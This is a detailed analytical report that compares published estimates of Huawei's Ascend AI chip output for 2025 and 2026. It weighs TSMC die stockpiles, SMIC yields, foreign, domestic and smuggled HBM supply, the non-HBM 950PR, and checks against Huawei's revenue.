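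Erich Grunewald put the chance that any TSMC dies remained in January 2026 at 44%. The SemiAnalysis forecast implies that some almost certainly did. Much of the difference could come from uncertainty about the size of the stockpile. At SemiAnalysis's rate of shipments, a stockpile of 2 million dies would have run out during 2025 unless SMIC had supplied some of what Huawei needed, while 2.9 million would probably have lasted into 2026. A probability near one half is reasonable for someone unsure which size is right.

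Epoch AI assumes that Huawei spent much of its stockpile of foreign parts in 2025 and would spend the rest in 2026. Its model works from the supply of memory and doesn't track dies separately, but its chip counts can be converted. Epoch counts roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs for late 2024 and 2025, and another 430,000 910Cs for 2026:

```
300,000 × 1 + (610,000 + 430,000) × 2    = 2,380,000 dies
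2,380,000 ÷ 0.80                         = 2,975,000 dies, with packaging losses
```

This total is slightly more than 2.9 million, and it leaves out most of 2024. Epoch counted 910,000 chips for late 2024 and 2025, with 800,000 of them in 2025, which leaves only about 110,000 for 2024. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 for all of 2024. The other 400,000 or so would need about 500,000 more dies even if they were all 910Bs, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million. Huawei would therefore have needed more than half a million 910-series dies from SMIC by the end of 2026. This is stronger evidence of SMIC's involvement than the 2025 totals, but it combines two organisations' figures and depends on Huawei finishing all 430,000 of the 910Cs that Epoch modelled for 2026.

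### Whether SMIC made Ascend dies in volume

Almost immediately after the first teardown, Shen wrote in *TSMC chips in Huawei AI accelerator cast doubt on SMIC's capabilities* that the teardown had left SMIC in a precarious position. A year later, IFP argued that China might not yet be making Huawei's AI chips at production volume. It relied mainly on the teardowns, which could not have detected dies from SMIC's 2025 wafers.

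Huawei's product plans led McGuire to suspect that TSMC had made nearly all of the earlier chips. Both versions of the Ascend 950, due in 2026, have less processing power than the 910C, and he thought this could mean that Huawei was struggling to produce advanced chips in China. His inference is reasonable, because companies don't usually replace their best chip with a slower one, and a forced move from TSMC to SMIC would explain why Huawei planned to.

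Epoch AI gives a similar explanation, that Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield, but it doesn't require SMIC's earlier output to have been close to zero. A poor yield on large dies is a good reason to shrink them whether SMIC had previously made ten thousand or a million. Huawei also gave up some of the smaller dies' area to hardware that makes the chip easier to program.

The evidence that SMIC made 910-series dies in volume is also indirect. It consists of the SemiAnalysis model, the banks' estimates of wafers and dies, and press reports of yields. ChosunBiz, reporting a 20% yield in June 2024, said the 910B had been in mass production for more than half a year, but the only 910B whose maker TechInsights has publicly identified came from TSMC. Patel and colleagues, who are the most confident that SMIC was producing in volume by 2025, agreed that it had struggled to start and that Huawei's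 production would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. SMIC probably made a substantial number of Ascend dies in 2025, but how many reached customers that year is much less certain.

The Ascend 950 gives better evidence for 2026. According to TrendForce, Huawei launched the first version, the 950PR, in an accelerator card called the Atlas 350. Epoch AI says the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter. The 950 uses a new die of a different size, so Huawei can't build it from the 910 dies in its stockpile. Epoch thinks SMIC makes the new die on its N+3 process, but no public teardown seems to have confirmed this. If Huawei had found another way to get dies made at TSMC, only a teardown would show it.

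SMIC can run N+3 for phones, as Ahmad and Wagner found when they took apart a Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the Kirin in March, but argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because the process is new and relies on DUV, so yields would be low on dies much larger than a phone processor. TechInsights expected that China might carry on anyway out of national pride, "despite it not being a commercial success". Its objection is therefore mostly about cost, and a government that wants the chips can pay for a lot of defective dies. Low yields are also less of a problem for the 950 than they would have been for the older design, because its dies are smaller.

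Epoch's estimate for 2026 depends heavily on SMIC overcoming this problem. It includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies, or nearly 2.7 million with a packaging yield of 80%. None of these dies can come from the TSMC stockpile. For 2025, TSMC could have made nearly all of the dies. An analyst who shares TechInsights' doubts could therefore accept Epoch's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 almost unchanged and still reject most of the 1.5 million it estimates for 2026.

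## Cap the count by the supply of HBM

Each Ascend chip that uses HBM needs four or eight stacks. Chinese companies have three sources: foreign stacks bought before the US controls took effect, stacks made in China, and stacks smuggled in since. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, these sources together support 750,000 chips, half of its total. Analysts mostly agree on the size of the foreign stockpile, largely because they use the same figure. Their forecasts of domestic output differ by more than a factor of three, and the smuggling estimate is based on two companies' revenue.

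### Why most models put the limit at memory

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make far more dies in 2025 than Huawei could pair with memory. Epoch AI assumes HBM will remain the binding constraint through 2028. Even IFP, which uses some of the lowest published die yields, calls HBM a chief bottleneck for Huawei.

There is also evidence from outside the models. During the 2025 trade talks, according to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. A government may ask only for what it expects to get, so prices are probably better evidence. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who said Chinese AI chipmakers had struggled to get enough advanced memory to increase output. They said HBM from unofficial channels could cost several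 times more. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose.

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, though a shortage of processor dies could have the same effect as a shortage of HBM.

### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Samsung had memory to sell because it had largely failed to win Western AI chip designers as customers. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if none are lost in assembly.

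*High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung. It counts 7 million stacks in the final month and another 6 million that Huawei and Baidu bought earlier, over nine months when the US government was signalling that controls were coming. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million. The three figures probably share an origin, so their agreement is weak evidence that the total is right.

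To find out how much was left for 2026, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025:

```
Huawei's share:            13,000,000 × 0.80        = 10,400,000 stacks
in 300,000 910Bs:          300,000 × 4              =  1,200,000
in 610,000 910Cs:          610,000 × 8              =  4,880,000
with packaging losses:     6,080,000 ÷ 0.80         =  7,600,000
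left for 2026:             10,400,000 − 7,600,000   =  2,800,000
910Cs from the remainder:  2,800,000 ÷ 8 × 0.80     =    280,000
```

The result is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in the assumptions move it a long way.

| Change to the calculation | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Packaging yield of 70% | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 410,000 |
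| 70% of the stacks went to Huawei | 150,000 |
| 90% of the stacks went to Huawei | 410,000 |
| 400,000 more 910Bs made in 2024 | about 80,000 |

The last row matters because Epoch AI's count leaves out most of 2024, when Huawei shipped about 400,000 more chips by SemiAnalysis's figures. If those chips used stacks from the same 13 million, they used at least 2 million of them. Whether they did depends on when the buying began. Epoch AI places it in the last few months of 2024, but Grunewald and Akula describe nine months of warning, which suggests that some of the buying happened earlier. Huawei may have used those earlier stacks straight away.

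The SemiAnalysis shipments for 2024 and 2025 contain between 7.9 and 8.9 million stacks of HBM, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. With an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have used 9.8 to 11.1 million stacks to make them, about all of the 10.4 million that Epoch AI assigns to it. This probably explains why Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and Epoch AI did not. The two organisations have nearly the same chip count for 2025, so most of their disagreement about 2026 comes from their different counts for 2024.

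### Forecasts of Chinese-made HBM

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. (300,000 would need 2.4 million stacks.) IFP gives SemiAnalysis's forecast as 2.2 million stacks, up from 40,000 in 2025. Grunewald and Akula expected CXMT and other Chinese manufacturers to make about 7 million in 2026, though they called their figures highly uncertain.

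They wrote "dies", but their arithmetic works only for stacks. Seven million stacks, at eight per chip and a 70% packaging yield, give 612,500 chips, close to the 600,000 they report. Seven million memory dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks.

Epoch AI works from CXMT's wafers and reports the result in chips: 240,000 units of the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM. It assumes that these have four stacks each, that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, and that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. If the 80% packaging yield applies to the 950DT too, CXMT's output can be worked out backwards:

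```
stacks in finished chips:   240,000 × 4            =   960,000
stacks Huawei needs:        960,000 ÷ 0.80         = 1,200,000
CXMT's output:              1,200,000 ÷ (0.75+0.10) = 1,410,000
```

Epoch's estimate is therefore a little below SemiAnalysis's and about a fifth of Grunewald and Akula's.

### Why the forecasts differ

The wafer figures come from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article. It estimates that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will use nearly 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. For eight-die HBM3 stacks, it assumes that 35% of the dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%.

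To convert a wafer count into a stack count, an analyst also needs the size of a memory die. If a die is 120 square millimetres, the usual formula gives about 528 dies per wafer, enough for 66 stacks, of which 16 would work. The wafer count depends heavily on how the analyst reads "30,000 by the end of 2026".

| Treatment of CXMT's HBM capacity | Wafers behind 2026 chips | Working stacks |
|---|---|---|
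| 30,000 a month all year, no lag | 360,000 | 5.8 million |
| Steady rise from 5,000 to 30,000, no lag | 210,000 | 3.4 million |
| The same rise, five-month lag | about 106,000 | 1.7 million |

The last row also assumes that HBM production rose steadily from nothing during 2025. Epoch AI also uses year-end rates and a five-month lag, and says that these two choices cut its 2026 estimate for domestic HBM by a factor of four. That is slightly more than the reduction in the table, which is what would happen if most of the growth came late in the year.

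To reach 7 million stacks with this die size, CXMT would have to run at its year-end rate for all of 2026, with no lag and a yield of nearly 30%. Grunewald and Akula may have reached that figure by expecting more wafers, higher yields or larger contributions from other companies. Higher yields were plausible at the time. Zakaria (2025) reported in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that some experts expected CXMT's HBM3 yield to stay below 40% until the second half of 2026, which allows for a higher yield after that.

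HBM is hard to make because many dies have to work together. CXMT has to etch vertical connections through each memory die, thin the dies and bond them on top of a base die that carries signals in and out. Zakaria says CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's bonding method, which heats and joins the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. The method is fast and helps remove heat, but thin dies can warp, and the compound has to be tuned to each factory's process.

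Taller stacks have lower yields. If a stack of eight dies survives assembly 70% of the time, each layer succeeds about 96% of the time, and a stack of twelve would survive only 59% of the time. Estimates with the same number of stacks can also assume different numbers of dies. IFP assumed that CXMT's stacks would have twelve dies, while Epoch AI assumes eight for the memory in the 950DT. The same number of stacks needs 50% more good dies at twelve per stack than at eight.

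CXMT could give HBM more wafers, but it would lose money. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and has higher margins. Ordinary DRAM brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, and the company's share-sale prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Their forecast assumes that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway, so it is partly a prediction about Chinese policy.

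### What is known by late 2026

Public evidence suggests that CXMT made little HBM in 2026. Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) says that in August CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a newer type than HBM3, and planned to expand production in 2027. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the HBM3E with their processors.

In October, Reuters' own sources said limited production would begin within two months, so the August report may have described samples. The sources put the yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and one said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E.

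That yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues modelled for HBM3, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reuters defines yield as the share of "chips" that meet specifications, and "chips" could mean single memory dies or finished stacks. If 20 to 30% of the dies work and stacking succeeds 70% of the time, the overall yield is 14 to 21%.

This production came too late for 2026, whatever its yield. With a five-month lag, memory wafers that CXMT started in November would end up in finished Ascends around April 2027. Any Chinese HBM in the 2026 total therefore had to come from earlier production. In June, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of HBM3 and might skip HBM3 to concentrate on HBM3E.

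In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Grunewald and Akula had thought CXMT might make Huawei's memory, or that Huawei might make it with partners. Some of what Huawei calls HBM may be the slower memory in the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks is not HBM.

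"In volume" is vague enough that SemiAnalysis's forecast could still be right. By IFP's calculation, 2.2 million stacks would be only about 1.4% of the HBM shipped worldwide in 2026, which an industry reporter might not call volume. Seven million is much harder to reconcile with these reports. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips also looks optimistic, because those chips need HBM3 or better from wafers that CXMT had started by about July. Without those chips, Epoch's total for 2026 would fall from 1.5 million to 1.26 million.

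Even less is known about XMC. Its share of the 240,000 is about 28,000 chips, and that number comes from Epoch AI's assumption that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

### Smuggled memory

The December 2024 controls covered separate HBM stacks but not HBM already built into a chip. According to Grunewald and Akula, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by loosely attaching Samsung stacks to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove and reuse the memory. Wang and colleagues describe other routes they believed were still open in June 2026, including purchases through foreign offices and shipments of partly assembled modules from third countries.

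Epoch AI estimates the quantity of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies it describes as Samsung distributors that allegedly took part in the smuggling. It treats their revenue above a baseline as these sales, divides by $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. The result is enough for about 150,000 910Cs from 2025 and 80,000 950DTs from 2026. Epoch calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says it should be treated as a scenario.

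The size of the revenue behind these chips can be reconstructed if the packaging yield is again 80%. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of HBM and Epoch's version of the 950DT has 96:

```
2025:  150,000 × 128 ÷ 0.80 ÷ 0.80 × $15  = $450 million
2026:   80,000 ×  96 ÷ 0.80 ÷ 0.80 × $15  = $180 million
```

Rising memory prices could account for some of that money. CXMT's average DRAM price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three consecutive quarters up to early 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, so it more than quadrupled. A memory distributor's revenue could therefore rise sharply without any smuggling. Unless the baseline allows for higher prices, the method will overcount smuggled stacks.

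The $15 price may also be too low. Epoch AI calls it "very conservative" when costing a hypothetical smuggling operation in 2028, meaning that the memory would probably cost more. When the amount of memory is instead estimated from known revenue, a price that is too low makes the estimate too high. Grunewald and Akula valued the 7 million stacks Samsung sold in the last month before the controls at more than $1 billion, or at least $9 per gigabyte at 16 gigabytes a stack. If smuggled HBM cost three times that, Epoch's estimate should fall by almost half. But middlemen may have kept much of the mark-up, in which case the distributors' price could have been close to $15.

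The timing is also a problem, because in September 2025 Patel and colleagues said that the trade through these two companies seemed to have stopped and that their revenue had returned to normal. A flow through them in 2026 would mean the trade had resumed. Smuggling through other companies wouldn't show up in these two companies' accounts, so the true figure could also be higher than Epoch's.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put the HBM stacks smuggled in 2025 into 910Cs that year and saved the same amount of its older Samsung memory for 2026. This raises the number of 910Cs possible in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. The assumption requires the 910C to accept the newer memory as well as the old. Epoch rules out the reverse exchange because it says the old stacks don't fit the 950DT. TechInsights found an older generation of Korean HBM in the 910Cs it opened, which doesn't support the assumption,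 but it opened too few to refute it.

About 230,000 of the 750,000 chips that Epoch expects to have HBM in 2026 depend on this inference from revenue. Halving the smuggled quantity would lower Epoch's overall total by 8%, but the number of chips with HBM by 15%.

### Packaging yield and stacks per chip

Analysts who agree on the number of stacks can still get different numbers of chips because they allow for different packaging losses. Grunewald and Akula assume that 70% of packages work, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. Patel and colleagues assume lower packaging yields than at ASE and Amkor, two large foreign packaging companies, but they don't subtract any losses when they convert 13 million stacks into 1.6 million 910Cs. Their result is useful as an upper limit but isn't directly comparable with estimates that include losses.

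| Stacks available | Packaging yield | Chips with eight stacks | Chips with four stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 100% | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| | 80% | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| | 70% | 175,000 | 350,000 |
| 7 million | 100% | 875,000 | 1,750,000 |
| | 80% | 700,000 | 1,400,000 |
| | 70% | 612,500 | 1,225,000 |

SemiAnalysis's forecast is usually quoted as 250,000 to 300,000 chips and Grunewald and Akula's as 600,000, a difference of about a factor of two. But the numbers of HBM stacks behind the forecasts differ by a factor of 3.5. The chip counts understate the disagreement because Grunewald and Akula deducted packaging losses and SemiAnalysis did not.

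Both forecasts also cover all of China's buyers. If Huawei gets 75% of the memory, as Epoch AI assumes for CXMT's output in 2026, 2 million stacks are enough for Huawei to make 150,000 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield. The rest of the memory would go to designers such as Cambricon.

The 910C is a convenient unit for these comparisons, but Huawei planned to use Chinese HBM in the 950DT. A 950DT has four stacks, half as many as a 910C, so the same memory makes twice as many chips. Computing power rises by only about a third, because each 950DT is less powerful. Epoch AI rates a 950DT at about half an Nvidia H100, while IFP's conversions imply about three-quarters of an H100 for a 910C. Eight stacks therefore provide about one H100's worth of computing in two 950DTs, compared with 0.76 in one 910C.

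### How processor dies could become the limit again

The move to four stacks per chip also doubles the number of processor dies needed to use the same supply of HBM. Both chips have two dies, so a 910C has four stacks for each die and a 950DT has two. Using seven million stacks would take 1.75 million dies if Huawei made 910Cs and 3.5 million if it made 950DTs, before any packaging losses.

The supply of dies could even have been the limit in 2026. The Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's forecast, most of them without HBM, need nearly 2.7 million working dies. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 84,000 wafers for AI chips in 2025. At the same volume in 2026, with 143 dies per wafer, SMIC would fall short if fewer than about 22% of the dies worked. Processing more wafers would lower that threshold.

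Samsung's 16-gigabyte stacks fit the 910C but not the 950DT, which needs 24-gigabyte stacks in Epoch's configuration, so using up the Samsung memory requires more of the 910C's older, larger dies. Finishing 430,000 more 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield takes about 1.08 million of them. On SemiAnalysis's shipment figures and the same packaging yield, Huawei had at most 440,000 TSMC dies left at the start of 2026. SMIC would have had to supply more than 600,000 others, either from its 2025 output or while it was starting production of the 950. If it couldn't, Huawei would have had Samsung memory left over. The production formula therefore has to be run separately for each type of chip, because extra memory for one can't make up for a shortage of dies for another.

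Memory is likely to become less scarce after 2026. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its DRAM wafers. Forty million stacks would be enough for 5 million 910Cs. Those chips would need 10 million good dies, which is close to the most SMIC could supply under most analysts' wafer and yield assumptions.

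Chip designers could also use less memory for each unit of computing power. Epoch AI notes that this would require more processor silicon per chip and could make SMIC's wafers the bottleneck. It describes its forecasts for domestic HBM as upper bounds if processor dies or packaging capacity runs short first.

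## Add the chips built without HBM

Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are Ascend 950PRs. HBM supply doesn't limit their production because they combine the same processor dies as the 950DT with slower memory. The best-known forecast of 2025 ruled out this kind of chip, and analysts can still reasonably disagree about whether to count 950PRs together with 910Cs.

### What Huawei disclosed about the memory

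Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced both chips on 18 September 2025 in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He said they would share a die but use different memory, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. He called both memories "proprietary HBMs" and described HiBL as a low-cost type, but he didn't name a manufacturer or explain how either is built.

| | 950PR | 950DT | 910C |
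|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Bandwidth (data delivered per second) | 1.6 TB | 4 TB | 3.2 TB |
| Launch date announced in 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Already on sale |

Epoch AI thinks HiBL is probably not HBM but something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. Its main evidence is a purported image of the 950PR, in which the memory modules seem to sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. HBM connects to the processor through thousands of tiny wires that only work over a very short distance. CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 and very little HBM. Sources quoted in Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026) said the chip used "traditional DDR memory", the family that LPDDR belongs to.

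The bandwidth figure alone wouldn't show whether the 950PR uses HBM. The 910C gets 3.2 terabytes a second from eight HBM stacks, so four stacks of the same speed would give exactly 1.6. Epoch also says CXMT may have designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei. If that memory were made on CXMT's HBM lines, the 950PR and 950DT would draw on the same scarce output, and the HBM limit would apply to both.

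The Reuters report gave a price of about 50,000 yuan for the 950PR card and about 70,000 for "a premium version with faster HBM memory". If the premium version was the 950DT, its price had more than tripled by September. If it was a second kind of 950PR, some of the chips that Epoch counts as free of HBM contain it.

### Why slow memory suits reading better than writing

A language model first reads the prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). During prefill the processor can work on all the prompt's tokens together, so it fetches each of the model's weights from memory once and uses it thousands of times. During decode each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to fetch the weights again for every token.

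Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and each token takes two operations per weight. Both versions of the 950 can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the times at full speed are:

```
arithmetic for one token, either chip:  200 billion ÷ 1,000 trillion = 0.2 ms
fetching the weights, 950PR:            100 GB ÷ 1,600 GB per second = 62.5 ms
fetching the weights, 950DT:            100 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 25 ms
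```

A 4,000-token prompt takes 800 milliseconds of arithmetic on either chip. Reading the weights from memory takes far less time, so the 950PR's slower memory adds almost no delay. When generating text, the 950PR produces at most 16 tokens a second and the 950DT at most 40, and the 950PR's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators can reduce the waste by generating answers for many users at once, because each fetch then serves all of them. In this example, the 950PR would need a batch of about 310 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 125 for the 950DT. The real gain from batching is smaller because the chip also has to store a record of each user's conversation (the KV cache) and read it back for every token.

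An operator can also run the two stages on different chips, and Huawei designed the 950 series for this. Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, and the 950DT as a chip for decode and training. According to Epoch, Huawei wanted to save its HBM for the work that needs it most.

### Epoch AI's mix for 2026

Epoch estimates the whole year's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It rates each 950 at about 0.51 of an H100, which leaves about 0.79 for each 910C. The shares in the table follow from those ratings and the chips' bandwidths.

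| Chip | Number | Source of memory | Share of chips | Share of computing power | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese and smuggled HBM | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The 750,000 is Huawei's plan, as two people described it to Reuters in March 2026, before mass production had begun.

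Memory probably wouldn't prevent Huawei from reaching it. The 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes in total. If an HBM wafer yields 16 working stacks of 24 gigabytes each, and an ordinary DRAM wafer yields three times as much memory, the ordinary wafer holds roughly 1,150 gigabytes. At that rate, the 950PRs would use about 3% of the wafers CXMT makes in a year.

Because HBM supply doesn't limit these chips, their number depends on processor dies and packaging. At an 80% packaging yield, 750,000 chips need nearly 1.9 million working dies. A 40% yield on the 910C's larger die implies a 58% yield on these dies, which would require about 23,000 wafers. If only 20% of these dies work, the requirement rises to about 66,000 wafers.

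SMIC also had to start those wafers early. Reuters' sources expected mass production from April and full shipments only in the second half of the year. JP Morgan estimated an eight-month lag, so chips finished between July and December would come from wafers started between November 2025 and April 2026. SMIC would have needed to start 3,800 wafers a month at the higher yield or 10,900 at the lower one. Morgan Stanley expected 7,000 a month for all AI chips in 2025. The plan looks feasible at the higher yield and very tight at the lower one, since SMIC had other AI chips to make in the same months.

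### The forecast that ruled these chips out

Ten days before Xu's announcement, Patel and colleagues wrote that two slower types of memory, LPDDR and GDDR (used on graphics cards), were "not suitable" for the leading language models or for large-scale inference (running trained models for users). They therefore counted only chips with HBM, and concluded that without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

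Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs on Chinese HBM could still be right, but their conclusion about all Ascends is wrong if Huawei makes enough 950PRs. If Huawei makes 300,000 910Cs, it would need more than 505,000 other chips to pass the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues counted for 2025. It would need about 670,000 950PRs to pass 2025's total computing power, because Epoch rates each 950PR as less powerful than a 910C. The planned 750,000 950PRs would exceed both numbers, though the second only narrowly.

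Demand for the 950PR is evidence against the claim that it is "not suitable", at least for inference. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, a model that runs on Huawei's chips. According to The Information, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had already ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to prepare for it. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) described a further rush after the release. The orders show that large companies expected to use the 950PR at scale, but they don't prove that it is good at inference, because Nvidia's best chips were hard to get and the buyers had few alternatives.

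Patel and colleagues have a stronger case on training. They cite modern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers is decode, the stage where slow memory hurts performance most. Huawei itself plans to use the 950DT for training.

Later estimates that used their forecast repeated the omission. David Feith, for example, took the low end of his range, 62,000 B300-equivalents, from it. Adding 750,000 950PRs would raise that figure by about 96,000, using Epoch's ratings and IFP's ratio of five 910Cs to one B300. McGuire avoided the problem because half the chips in his 2026 scenarios were 950s.

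### Whether a 950PR counts as one chip

The 950PR is a complete AI processor with as much memory as a 910C. It uses as many of SMIC's dies as a 950DT does, so an estimate of Chinese manufacturing that left it out would miss a large part of what SMIC makes.

Some buyers may even find the 950PR faster than a 910C. Reuters' sources said it offered slightly more raw computing power, while Epoch rates it more than a third lower. The difference is probably due to number formats. Epoch rates both chips against the H100, but it uses 8-bit speeds for the 950PR and 16-bit speeds for the 910C, which doesn't support the 8-bit format FP8. Epoch's rating implies that the 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The 950PR does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is 28% more, though each is less precise.

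Huawei, however, was asking about three times as much for the 950DT as for the 950PR, which has the same processor dies but slower memory, so it evidently didn't expect customers to treat the two as interchangeable. In September 2026 a 950PR card cost more than 80,000 yuan and a 910C more than 110,000, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, which relayed a Reuters report. The 950DT was quoted at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), a price also reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

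A comparison with Nvidia that counts the 950PR on Huawei's side should also count cards like the RTX Pro 6000 on Nvidia's. Epoch says the 950PR most resembles the RTX Pro 6000, an Nvidia card without HBM that has the same bandwidth and 4-bit speed. But Epoch describes the 5.9 million Nvidia chips in its comparison as primarily Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, which both use HBM.

The 950PR should count as an AI chip but be listed in its own row. A single total would show Huawei's output nearly doubling, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. The combined computing power of those chips rises by only about half, if the 2025 chips had the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs that Patel and colleagues gave.

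### Shipments by autumn 2026

Huawei has given a deployment figure for its older machines but not for the new ones. At its annual conference in September 2026, it said customers had more than 1,000 supernodes (large groups of chips wired to work as one computer) built from 910Cs, and that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). It also planned to open a cloud service running on the 950 in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Both announcements show that 950s exist in working systems, but a few thousand chips would be enough for either the commercial supernodes or the cloud service.

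Huawei's Xu also said capacity was too tight to satisfy even Chinese demand, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). That could be true whether Huawei is shipping 750,000 950PRs to customers who want more or falling short of its plan.

The price of the 950PR suggests that HBM wasn't the only shortage. It rose by at least a third during 2026, from about 60,000 yuan, while the price of the 910C, which does use HBM, rose by about 22%. Ordinary memory had also become much more expensive, and customers who couldn't get chips with HBM may have bid up the price of the 950PR. A shortage of SMIC's dies would raise its price too.

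The evidence for large numbers of 950DTs is much weaker. The first cluster built on the chip began operating in mid-November and cost 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Even if the whole budget went on cards at 250,000 yuan each, it would buy only 4,000. Huawei was a partner in the project and may have charged less, but even at half price the budget would buy only 8,000.

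Epoch's estimate of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 is probably too high, because the chip's first reported cluster started only six weeks before the end of the year. Huawei could still have finished many chips by November that weren't yet running, and the supernodes it announced in September may have contained some, since it didn't say which version they used. The 950PR figure is easier to believe, though still unconfirmed, because that chip had at least half a year of planned full shipments.

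Estimates for 2027 will need the same separate row. In 2025 Xu announced a single Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, but Huawei now plans a 960DT for the first quarter of that year and a 960PR for the third. Epoch saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap of further chips without HBM, but if the 960PR follows the pattern of the 950PR, HBM supply will again limit only part of the total.

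## Check the result against outside evidence

Revenue and chip prices provide a useful test of bottom-up estimates, which don't use either. Huawei reportedly took in $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025. That would be $37,500 per chip if it sold 200,000, about three times the price of a 910C card, or about $9,400 per chip if it sold 800,000, somewhat less than the card's price. Shipment counts, large orders and the accounts of other Chinese designers provide more tests, though some may share sources with the estimates.

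### Revenue and prices

The revenue figure comes from the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, which also reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it had already received. Reuters' sources said that a 910C card cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026, or about $12,900 at 7 yuan to the dollar. The table uses an assumed price of half that for the 910B, which has one die instead of two.

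| Estimate for 2025 | Chips | $7.5 billion divided by chips | Value at card prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | at least $37,500 | at most $2.6 billion |
| McGuire, median scenario | 400,000 910Cs | $18,750 | $5.1 billion |
| Bloomberg | 300,000 910Cs, up to 400,000 910Bs | at least $10,700 | up to $6.4 billion |
| Patel and colleagues | 653,000 910Cs, 152,000 910Bs | $9,300 | $9.4 billion |

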